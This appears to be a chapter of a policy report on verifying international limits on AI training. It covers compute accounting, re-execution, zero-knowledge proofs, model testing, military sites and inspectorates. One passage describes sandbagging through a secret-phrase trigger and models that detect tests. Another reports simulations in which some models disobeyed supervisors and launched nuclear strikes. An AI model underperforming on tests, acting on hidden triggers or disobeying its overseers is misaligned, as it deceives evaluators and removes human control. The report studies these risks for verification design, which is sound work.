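Many existing chips lack the security features this requires. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier instead record hashes and timestamps of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The state would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

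Once it has the hashes, the verifier picks random segments of the training run, each between two snapshots. For each segment, the state loads the first snapshot, the data and the code onto computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. Those computers confirm that the files match the hashes, repeat the training and compare the result with the second snapshot. The verifier learns only whether the check succeeded.

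If 5% of the segments are false, checking 60 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one of them. If the state divided the run into 10,000 segments of equal length, the verifier would repeat only 0.6% of the work. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, 100 H100s could do that in less than two days.

Rarer cheating is harder to catch. If 1% of the segments are false, 60 random checks find one only 45% of the time, and the verifier needs about 300 checks to reach 95%. A state might need to falsify only one segment, by training a forbidden model elsewhere and claiming that this segment turned the permitted model into it. Sixty random checks among 10,000 segments would find the false one 0.6% of the time. But the model would probably have to change implausibly fast in that segment, so the trusted computers could look for unusually large jumps between snapshots and check those segments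 too.

A perfect match shows that the declared run took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues therefore propose comparing the declared work with the total computation that sensors indicate. Suppose 10,000 H100s were busy for 30 days, which is 300,000 chip-days, and verified records account for 285,000. The missing 15,000 chip-days are just over half of what a state needs to reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Yet they are only 5% of the total, less than the 5.9% that even the tightest power-based limit in the previous section left room for. At a site this large, the accounts would be too imprecise to enforce a strict cap even if re-execution were flawless.

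### Forged records

Shavit defined the problem of telling a true training record from a forgery but did not solve it. The idea of repeating segments of a training run came from "proof of learning", a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove that they owned a model. Other researchers soon found ways to forge records that passed the check. A government would be harder to catch than a model thief, because it knows the true record and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the original run.

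Committing to the data in advance makes forgery much harder, because a state cannot prepare a false record that leads to a particular snapshot before it knows what the snapshot will contain. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) used a commitment to the order of the data to rule out forgeries that others had demonstrated on small models. But Shavit noted that it is unclear how to extend this defence to reinforcement learning, in which a model can generate its own data during training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as increasingly important to the abilities of leading models, which makes this gap more serious.

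Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that keeps such records during real training. After every update to the model, the system adds a compact fingerprint to a signed chain of records, and it repeats a random 1% of the updates. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When training was split across chips, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. It detected nearly every attempt to add, remove or replace enough data to poison a model.

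These are good results, but Liu and Sharma designed the system to help scientists trust each other's papers. The checking software runs on the trainer's own machines, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter it, which an intelligence agency might well be able to do. Overhead was one of Shavit's main worries, and their tests show that keeping and sampling records can add little of it. The tests do not show that the records would withstand a hostile government. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated proof of training as needing research and development.

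### Why two honest runs can differ

Repeating a calculation on an AI chip does not always give exactly the same answer, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips divide long sums into many parts, and a different chip, software version or number of simultaneous requests can change the order in which they combine the parts. In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so small differences grow.

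This complicates the match because even the smallest difference changes the hash completely. The verifier can instead accept results that are close enough, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes for customers who want to check an AI company's work. But a narrow tolerance leads to false accusations, and a wide one makes cheating easier. Cankaya (2026) warns in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that a state could hide messages or extra computation in unexplained differences.

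Cankaya found that most of the apparent randomness in inference disappears if the verifier knows the conditions of the run, including the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, how the operator divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips handled together. With those fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except in a few programs that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips, so a verifier may not need the inspected state's hardware to check its work. The emulator does not cover Huawei's chips, and the experiments did not include training.

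Exact repetition slows training more than inference. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that it slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. In some larger training runs, which also split individual layers of the model among chips, the available settings for exact repetition cut the speed of the connections between chips by 64–89%. Exact matching therefore looks practical for much inference, but verifiers of the largest training runs may have to accept approximate matches for some time.

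### Computers that both sides can trust

Re-execution requires trust in the computers that repeat the work instead of in the state's data centre. One possible solution is confidential computing, which runs the program in a protected area of the chip that the operator cannot read. Both sides approve the program in advance, the state loads its model, the verifier loads its tests, and only the agreed result comes out. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

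Improving the chips may not be enough, because each side would also have to trust whoever made them. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change left the chip's layout intact and was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

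Harack and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in each state's ordinary data centres and running the computations that involve secrets in a jointly verified data centre. This division makes sense because a device with one simple task is easier to check than an AI chip, and the two governments could concentrate their most thorough checks on a single facility. That facility could repeat training segments or test models and release only the agreed results.

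They think states could verify rules on data centres in this way within a few years, if they made a serious effort. But the shared facility's contents would make it an extraordinary target for spies. If it stood on neutral ground, each government would have to send its most valuable models to a building it did not control.

Cankaya's design keeps secrets inside the inspected state's data centre and does not need chips that both sides trust. Each side would install its own computers in a sealed area of the data centre. Both sets would receive the same files and repeat the same work, and a result would leave the area only if both sets produced it. The inspected state would see everything the verifier's computers sent out. Simple optical parts, such as fibre splitters and one-way links, would control the flow of data, and inspectors could examine them under a microscope.

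A government would probably find this easier to accept than sending models abroad, though it would still have to let its rival's computers process them. The design is a working draft, and Cankaya published it partly so that experts could find its mistakes. It specifies what counts as a failed check, which many proposals leave vague. A state fails outright if it cannot produce a file that matches its hash. If the repeated work gives a different result, or the two sides' computers give different results, the parties investigate, because the cause could be a fault. Cankaya would also limit the number of faults, because a dishonest verifier could leak information one bit at a time by causing them deliberately.

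### Proofs that need no trusted machine

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for trusted computers. It is a mathematical certificate that a calculation followed stated rules, and it reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. Anyone can check a proof quickly on their own machine, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of fine-tuning that leaves most of the model unchanged takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

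Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a state could avoid most of this cost by training at nearly normal speed, committing to intermediate results, and proving only the small samples that the verifier picks. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. The paper's title overstates the evidence, since they acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated the riskiest part, a proof of the backward calculations in training, for a model with even a million parameters. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, training runs spread over several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters at a time, as many leading models do.

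Another option is to prove that no large training run took place, which is all a verifier would need to know during a halt on training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference naturally has a property that frontier training cannot have, and proposes ways to check for it without seeing confidential information.

### Testing a secret model

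The same methods could let a verifier run safety tests on a model it never sees. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the two sides first agree on how to score the test, and the developer commits to the model. The verifier chooses the test material only after that, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit it. The developer then runs the test and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model earned the claimed score.

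Liang and colleagues timed the main components on text of 512 tokens, or word fragments. Producing the proof took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. At 131 seconds each, 10,000 test items would take one chip about 15 days, or 100 chips a few hours. The method does not show how the developer trained the model, so it could support a rule about safety tests but not a cap on compute.

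These timings are for scoring a given text. Many dangerous abilities appear only when a model writes long answers or works through a task, and proving that a model generated a text takes more work than proving that it scored one. But proof systems seem to be getting faster quickly. One system that Xia and colleagues list handles at most 174 tokens a minute from a very small model, while a company's blog post reports 53 tokens a second (about 3,200 a minute) from a model with 31 billion parameters.

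The verifier also has to know that the tested model is the one the state uses. Scher and Thiergart would check that the code and model file are the same in testing and in use, which can be done by comparing hashes. The verifier could then randomly pick logged answers from normal operation and have the trusted computers reproduce them with the tested model. If the state had substituted another model, the answers would usually differ, and Cankaya's exact matching would reveal even small changes. Any further training would change the hash, so the state would have to submit the new version for testing.

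The software around a model matters too, because a model with a web browser and a laboratory's design tools can do more than the same model alone. Cankaya would have states commit to that software as well. None of this would reveal a second model running on undeclared chips, or on declared chips whose work the accounts do not fully cover.

### What a passed test leaves open

A verified score proves only that a particular model earned that score on a particular test. Baker and colleagues point out that the parties would still need to analyze separately whether a model that earns the required score is safe enough.

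Some tests also depend on people. For example, an expert may have to judge whether a model's advice would help somebody make a pathogen, or a laboratory may have to try the advice. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves, in a standard mathematical model of cryptography, that zero-knowledge proofs cannot cover every calculation that relies on such outside answers. It also shows that the proofs can cover these calculations if the outside source signs each answer cryptographically. A signature would prove that the expert gave the answer, but not that the answer was right, and the expert would still have to read the secret model's output.

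Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with. A government could train a model to answer questions about pathogens badly unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. Choosing the questions after the government had committed to the model would not help, because the model would answer any question on the subject badly. The proof would be valid, but the score it certified would understate the model's abilities. A model might also underperform without anyone intending it, since recent models can detect a test, as Rost noted. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges in testing models.

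The verifier could make sandbagging harder by briefly training a copy of the model on the suspect task inside the trusted facility, a kind of test that Shavit mentions. If the model already had the ability but had not shown it, this training might bring it out. A poor score after the training would be better evidence that the ability was absent than a poor score alone, but it would not be proof.

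Verified training records could also help, because they should contain the data used to train a model to fail. Finding that data among trillions of words could be very difficult, even for a program allowed to read everything. A state may also have no trustworthy records for models it trained before joining the agreement.

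## Monitoring military and intelligence programmes

All the checks described so far require a government to let someone count its chips, attach a meter or repeat part of a training run. Governments are least likely to allow this at military and intelligence sites, which are also the sites their rivals most want to inspect.

### What outsiders know

Some American military AI is public knowledge because private companies help to build it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reports that the defence contractor Anduril works with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. Contractors build systems that assign tasks to drones and suggest to soldiers how to attack a target. The Pentagon has a strategy for linking its command networks, in which AI sorts information so that commanders can decide faster. The strategy includes the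 networks that control nuclear weapons.

These partnerships suggest that the American armed forces often adapt commercial models, but they do not show how much compute the forces use or what intelligence agencies have trained on secret data. The Chinese and Russian governments publish even less about their programmes. Epoch AI's estimates for China count the chips that Chinese companies own, so they do not show how many the army owns or rents.

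Satellite pictures can show a new data centre on a military base, but not whether its chips are used to train a model, plan supply routes or translate intercepted calls.

Adapting an existing model is even harder to detect because it takes so little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each word fragment, so further training of a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion fragments of secret text would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do this in less than a day, and it is far below the 10²² FLOP at which the MIRI draft treaty would require a report. A rule based on compute could reveal that an intelligence agency was building a large new model, but not that it had adapted an existing one.

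### Reassurance and exposure

Governments may refuse inspections even when a limit on weapons would benefit them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this as a conflict between transparency and security. An agreement has to give the verifier a good enough chance of detecting cheating without revealing so much that the verifier gains a large military advantage. Inspectors who confirm that a base has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If the conflict is severe, no level of inspection will reassure the verifier without endangering the inspected state. The verifier might even break the agreement to exploit a weakness its inspectors found.

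In the earlier two-state example, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Suppose that every ten percentage points of detection probability require inspections that expose secrets worth 0.5 to the inspected state. Deterring ordinary cheating required a detection probability of a third. Inspections at that level would expose secrets worth about 1.7 and leave the state with 1.3, which is still better than racing. Deterring a government that hoped for lasting dominance required about 78%, which would expose secrets worth 3.9 and leave the state with −0.9, so it would rather race. If inspectors could reach 78% while exposing half as much, the state would keep just over 1, only slightly better than racing. The figures are invented, but the example shows why protecting secrets during inspections can matter as much as improving sensors.

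Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three arms races that together account for almost 40% of global arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

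Their third case is Iraq after the Gulf War. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. The inspections never fully reassured other countries, which contributed to the war of 2003. This explanation is incomplete, since Iraq was hiding a weapons programme in 1991. But it suggests that a government may keep obstructing inspections after it has stopped cheating, and a verifier of secret AI sites would have to expect the same.

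Coe and Vaynman also find that states accepted inspections in the rare cases where the conflict between transparency and security was mild. Whether AI could be such a case depends on how easily inspectors can get the evidence they need without seeing everything else. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise, with fermenters, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre is large and fixed like a silo, but one cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the army. An inspector who checks how the chips are connected and how busy they are could also learn how fast the state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

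### Better analysis

Better software could reduce how much a state has to disclose, because a verifier could learn more from less data, but Daley argues that it can also expose more of the state's secrets. A series of harmless-looking reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts can combine these reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and purchase records. The inspected state also has to worry about what future software will extract from data the verifier has stored.

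Daley expects this to become a loop. The state releases less data because it fears what a rival could infer, so the verifier is less certain and asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter inspections, which makes the state more afraid of spying. In the two-state example, software that doubled both the detection probability and the harm from the same records would not bring an agreement any closer.

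This mechanism is plausible, but Daley does not measure how fast either effect grows, and they need not grow together. The simulated power meter described earlier detected most undisguised training with only two readings a second, which should reveal far less than a probe that takes millions of readings a second. A verifier can therefore sometimes detect training even after discarding most of the detail. Daley's argument is stronger for rules that require a verifier to know what a model was trained on or what it can do.

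### Limiting what inspectors learn

Some secrets cannot be protected because they are the evidence a verifier needs. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, gives the example of an agreement that requires a state to reveal where its military bases are. The verifier then has a list of targets, whatever procedures the two sides adopt. Similarly, no effective rule on computing power could let an army conceal how many AI chips it has.

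The parties have more control over secrets that inspectors happen to see. Vaynman suggests using sensors with a fixed, coarse resolution, or sensors that collect data only at agreed times. The inspected state must be able to confirm that the sensors work as promised. It has reason to be suspicious, because American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component.

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the rule being checked. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, a state can cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. At a military data centre, officials could remove documents, switch off screens and lead the inspectors along a curtained corridor to the racks. The inspectors should still be able to tell whether a building holds 500 chips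 or 5,000, but they would struggle to establish what the chips have been doing, because the screens and logs that officials want to hide may contain that information. Daley would use managed access when other evidence suggests a violation, which would keep visits rare but make each one look like an accusation.

Governments could also keep AI data centres away from sensitive sites, which Harack and colleagues list among the best practices for verification. Inspectors could then reach the chips without passing, for example, a submarine dock. Choosing a separate site for a new data centre would cost little, but moving one already on a base would be expensive. Separation would protect the base but not secret work done in the data centre itself, such as an agency's intelligence analysis.

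Inspectors could instead examine the chips without seeing their output, by counting and sealing the racks, checking the cables and reading a power meter. But *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals such as a model's training compute, or the share of computing that goes to training, would not be enough to stop covert development. This is a good objection to using a power meter to enforce a strict cap at a large site, where the readings can fail to rule out a forbidden run. It is weaker against a rule about the hardware itself, such as a limit on how many chips may be connected at high speed, because an inspector can check that without knowing what the chips are used for.

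An AI auditor could also examine the secret records and give the verifier only true-or-false answers. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes running the auditor in a protected area of a computer, where it would read the raw files. The auditor could judge what a piece of code is for, which a mathematical proof cannot do. The proposal limits the questions so that a hostile verifier could extract only about 80 bits per session, equivalent to the answers to about 80 yes-or-no questions.

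The 80 bits released in one session are far too few to reconstruct a large program, but a military secret can be much shorter. Thirty-six bits are enough to identify one 100-metre square anywhere on Earth, so a single session could in principle reveal the locations of two secret sites. Daily sessions for a year would release up to 29,000 bits. The parties would have to agree on which questions could be asked and how many.

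The auditor also has to be capable enough for the job. In the most private version, a small model does all the work inside the protected area. The more capable version sends requests to outside models such as GPT or Gemini, and an intelligence agency is very unlikely to allow that. Both versions depend on confidential computing, which has considerable weaknesses against a hostile state.

Daley proposes a general standard for such methods, called "filterability". The verifier's answer about compliance should be separable from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Technical bodies would test how much information leaks over many questions and when someone combines the answers with other data. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow tasks, but considers it unproven that this could work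 for a whole regime facing a hostile state. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic that new tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing secrets. Both could be right, because a tool may leak very little by itself while a rival's intelligence agency learns a good deal by combining the tool's results with other sources.

### Data centres and weapons

A rule on large training runs can cover a military data centre because it does not depend on what the model is for. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100-days whether the model designs medicines or selects targets, so inspectors need the same evidence in both cases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* proposes monitoring the compute that participating countries use for military AI. The paper hypothesises that compute correlates more closely with specific risks in military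 systems than in AI generally. If so, compute limits would be especially useful for controlling military AI, but the paper presents this as a question for research. One reason for doubt is that a small amount of additional training might make a commercial model much more useful to a military.

Rules on the software inside weapons are much harder to check. A drone may carry one small chip that runs a trained model, so no compute threshold applies to it. Armies have thousands of weapons and move them around, so inspectors cannot monitor them as they would a building. A drone's ability to fire without permission may depend on software that a technician could replace after the inspectors leave. Harack and colleagues' low rating for such rules reflects technical limits as well as political sensitivity. An examination thorough enough to determine how a weapon behaves could also show an enemy how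 to deceive it.

Inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by its neutron emissions, but they have no comparable way to tell from a model's files whether it would obey an order not to fire. Help Net Security describes a study in which five older models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in simulated crises, and all five tended to escalate. In a later study of twelve models, some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Simulations are weak evidence about real weapons, but these results give a rival reason to want to know more about a military model than how much compute went into it.

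*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for the Georgetown University think tank CSET, proposed that weapons inspectors examine only "verification zones", the parts of a system that AI must not control, such as the part that fires the weapon. Inspectors could also look for AI chips and trace what they were connected to. After the inspection, a hash of the approved code would reveal any later changes, and a sensor attached to the weapon would check the radiation from the weapon's electronics for unusual patterns.

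Verification zones would protect much of a weapon's design, but the firing software is probably among the parts an army least wants to show. A hash helps only if inspectors can later read the loaded code. An army would probably also remove a foreign-approved sensor before a battle, when the rule would matter most. Mittelsteadt acknowledged that the methods needed more research to show whether they were technically and practically workable.

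### The November 2026 statement

The United States and China have made a promise about military AI without any such inspections. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", but he described no means of checking compliance. AsiaOne reported on 21 November that he called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements and said competition over AI would not affect it.

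Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the promise would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

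Bessent's version of the promise is still broader than earlier ones, because it covers "major" conventional operations as well as nuclear weapons. In September 2024, China declined to sign a non-binding declaration in Seoul that humans should make the key decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Xi's agreement with Biden two months later, which GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes as a first for the two countries, covered only nuclear weapons.

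A verifier would struggle to judge what counts as "major" or "involved". An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a machine's list is involved in each decision, but may not have thought about any of them. Inspectors might confirm that a weapon needs a human signal before it fires, but not how carefully somebody considered whether to send it. CBS News reported that the two governments agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. That agreement may be more useful, because one side could at least ask the other whether an attack was a mistake.

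### Three options for secret sites

An agreement on large training runs would have to exempt military sites, allow limited inspections of them, or require all large training runs to take place at monitored sites.

| Option | Main cost to the inspected state | Main risk for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt military sites | Almost none | Forbidden training moves to exempt sites |
| Inspect under limits | Some exposure of secrets, and delays during visits | Officials hide evidence along with unrelated secrets |
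| Move large training | New chips and buildings, and less secrecy about large projects | Chips left at secret sites go back to training |

An exemption is the easiest option to negotiate, but its effect depends on the cap and the size of the exempt site. Exempting a site with 10,000 H100s would matter little under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it would make a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP almost meaningless, because the site could exceed it in about three days. A site with 100 H100s would need about 290 days. A small exemption might therefore be tolerable, but confirming that the site stayed small would require some inspection.

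Managed access, or inspection under limits, saves the state the cost of moving, but it has to work at every secret site, including those where the buildings themselves are sensitive. If the rule concerns how much training took place, inspectors need evidence about the work done on the chips as well as the chips themselves, and managed access is weakest at providing evidence about the work.

Moving large training runs to a monitored site costs more money. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a government would pay roughly $310 million for 10,000 of them, excluding the building and electricity. It could train a large model at the monitored site on unclassified material, then copy the model to a classified site and adapt it with secret data. The adaptation would normally need too little compute to exceed the cap.

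Armies would still need many chips at classified sites to run their models, and the same chips could train new ones. An agreement could require them to keep these chips in small groups with slow connections between groups, which would make it hard to train large models. Inspectors on a managed-access visit could check this arrangement without seeing the classified work. It would limit training only until developers learned to train large models over slow connections.

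Moving large training seems the best of the three options for a strict cap, because inspectors would have the simplest question to answer at the most secret sites. It would also reveal the existence and size of a government's largest military training projects, and a government that considered those facts vital secrets would probably insist on an exemption. The verifier would have to accept not seeing how armies and intelligence agencies adapted their models afterwards.

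## Who would run the inspections

How much an army will show an inspector depends partly on who employs the inspector. A Chinese general might admit a technician from a neutral country to a data centre but refuse an American officer. Proposals differ most in who appoints the inspectors, which sites they may enter, who sees their data and who can block a finding. Where a proposal doesn't settle one of these points, the table follows the existing organisation on which the proposal is modelled.

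| Body | Who appoints inspectors | What they may enter | Who sees the data | Who can block a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual inspection by two powers | Each government | Sites that the treaty names | The two governments | Nobody |
| New treaty inspectorate | Its director | Declared sites, and others that look suspicious | Its staff, with reports to members | No single state, but members vote on violations |
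| Existing UN body, such as the IAEA | Its director | Whatever a new agreement adds to its mandate | Its staff, with reports to members | No single state on its board |
| Certification of jurisdictions | The certifying organisation | Mainly regulators' offices and records | The organisation and the regulator | Depends on its voting rules |
| Coalition led by the United States and China | Both governments and a technical body | Any site above 16 H100-equivalents, with less access at sensitive ones | The technical body and both governments | Either government |

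### Washington and Beijing in charge

Mutual inspection needs the least bureaucracy. Under the INF and START treaties, each side inspected the other, so American inspectors reported to Washington and no committee could soften their findings. But other countries have little reason to believe such reports. If the United States accused China of a hidden training run, India and Brazil would have to rely on the word of a government with a stake in the dispute.

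The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, adds a small organisation to this arrangement. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others. The council appoints a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, to run a technical body with seven divisions, including chip tracking and legal compliance. The two governments also continue to check each other independently.

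The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the technical body. If a formal finding of a violation counts as a decision, the accused government could block it. The council also approves challenge inspections, so as Article III is written, the United States could stop an inspection of an American site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it within 12 hours. An AI treaty should copy that rule, because neither member of a two-member council could then stop an inspection alone.

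The veto does less damage than it might seem to, because Chinese inspectors could still tell Beijing what they saw. It would mainly prevent the organisation from sharing the inspectors' findings with anyone else.

Countries outside the council would have no vote, though the council could invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information. Scher and colleagues accept this because a small council can respond faster. Taiwan needs a special arrangement, since it makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a party to treaties such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It already admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar agreement for AI.

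### An "IAEA for AI"

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, argues for an International AI Agency in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Like the IAEA, the agency would set standards, carry out inspections and spread the benefits of the technology. Sharing benefits would give countries without leading laboratories a reason to join, and 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA. As a stronger incentive, Belfield would let only countries that meet the agency's standards import the most advanced chips.

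The agency would develop in five steps. National AI safety institutes would first test leading models, then share data and methods. Governments would then agree on common standards at international summits. Monitoring would follow, starting with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the documents they promised. Trials of data centre inspections would come last.

One criticism Belfield answers is that the main powers agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Writing in September 2024, Belfield saw a "remarkable degree of agreement" that advanced AI could threaten national security, and expected tests of new models to provide more evidence. This reply looks weaker now that the US government rejects anything resembling global governance. Another criticism is that software is intangible. Belfield replies that training requires vast amounts of equipment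 and electricity, which is true but does not help inspectors find a finished model.

The remaining criticism is that the IAEA has failed, though Belfield cites assessments that it has been remarkably successful. The agency's record supports both views, since its routine inspections worked for declared material but missed Iraq's secret programme.

A bigger problem for monitoring state programmes is that the plan relies on national regulation of companies. An American safety institute can credibly test a company's model, but the Chinese government would not trust its findings about a Pentagon model. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train their most advanced models in a joint public-private project. That project would be among the most important in the world to inspect, and its owners would be some of the agency's most powerful members.

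Governments could instead give the work to the IAEA itself, which already carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues oppose this and want a purpose-built inspectorate. They are probably right, because the IAEA's staff are experts on nuclear material, and a dispute over Iran could easily disrupt the agency's work on AI.

### Certifying whole countries

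In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify jurisdictions. It would check whether a country's authorities enforced agreed standards, and those authorities would inspect individual companies. Belfield compares it to the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering, and says its difference from an IAEA-style agency is a matter of degree.

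Governments might readily accept certification because it would need few international inspectors and would mostly keep foreigners out of laboratories. But Trager and colleagues designed it for civilian AI, and it would work badly for state programmes because the regulator and the programme belong to the same government. An AI regulator is unlikely to shut down its own country's intelligence agency the way an aviation authority can ground an airline.

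### Inspections that no state has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an organisation modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry, but with a sensor network like the nuclear test ban's. Its monitoring system would have three layers. The first would be continuous monitoring, using data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, plus readings that operators volunteer. The second would be on-site inspections after an anomaly in the data or a request from a member. The third would be routine visits to the most important sites.

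The third layer is a right to conduct challenge inspections, which an anomaly in computing activity would trigger automatically. Inspectors would go to the site without any government having to accuse another. The need for such an accusation is the main obstacle to challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty.

Automatic triggers are useful only if they don't go off too often. The whole-building power meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated gave three false alarms in 2,000 days of readings without a large training run. Suppose that 1,325 data centres, the upper estimate for sites above 10 megawatts, each had such a meter and none was training a large model. They would produce about two false alarms a day, or 725 a year. The IAEA carries out about four times as many verification activities a year, so an inspectorate could probably cope, particularly if it asked for an explanation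 before sending inspectors. The false-alarm rate in real data centres could be much higher.

The first layer would be weak against a government that wanted to hide something. Such a government can generate electricity at a military site, avoid commercial cloud services and disclose nothing voluntarily. The triggers would work best at declared sites where the inspectorate had its own meters. Governments would also have to agree in advance on how large an anomaly must be to count as a trigger, and those with secret programmes would have a reason to argue for a high threshold.

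### Inspectors from countries without leading laboratories

The Lowy Institute article argues that countries without leading AI laboratories make better verifiers. A country with such laboratories might go easy on its own companies or use an inspection to steal a rival's methods. Australia has no such laboratory to favour and no leading programme that would benefit from stolen secrets.

Australia also has experience with arms control. When the nuclear test ban talks stalled in 1996 because a single state could block the text, Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly. It now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. But its AI Safety Institute, which has A$29.9 million in funding over four years, has no explicit mandate for verification, and its arms control office covers only nuclear and chemical treaties.

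The argument has some force, but having no leading laboratory does not make a country neutral. The Lowy Institute article concedes that Beijing and Washington would be unlikely to trust Australia equally, because it is an American ally. A country that is far behind but hopes to catch up may also gain a great deal from a stolen training method. Countries with fewer conflicts of interest also tend to have fewer people who have trained a large model. Mixed teams might be the best compromise, with neutral officials leading the inspection and specialists from both rivals checking the technical work.

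### Pay, terms and money

Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives in the private sector.

Matching the lower end of industry pay would cost little by the standards of AI. Salaries for the 232 inspectors in Shavit's worldwide estimate would total about $30 million a year at $130,000 each, and about $116 million at $500,000, which is less than half the price of 10,000 H100s. It may be harder to persuade governments to let an international official earn several times as much as a minister.

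Term limits make recruitment harder. The OPCW generally limits staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses expertise as a result. Turnover has benefits in AI, where an inspector's knowledge can be out of date within two years, but an inspectorate would also lose the people who knew how a particular government hid things. Shorter contracts for technical specialists and longer ones for experienced investigators would make more sense than one limit for everybody.

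Governments would want to vet the inspectors. IAEA agreements let a state reject individual inspectors, which offers some protection against spies but also lets the state exclude the people most likely to find violations. An AI treaty could limit the number of rejections and require the state to accept a replacement quickly.

Conflicts of interest would be hard to avoid because the field is small. Many of the best candidates would come from the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the leading AI companies. An inspectorate could ban its inspectors from owning shares in AI companies and make them wait before inspecting a former employer, but excluding anyone with friends at a laboratory would leave very few candidates.

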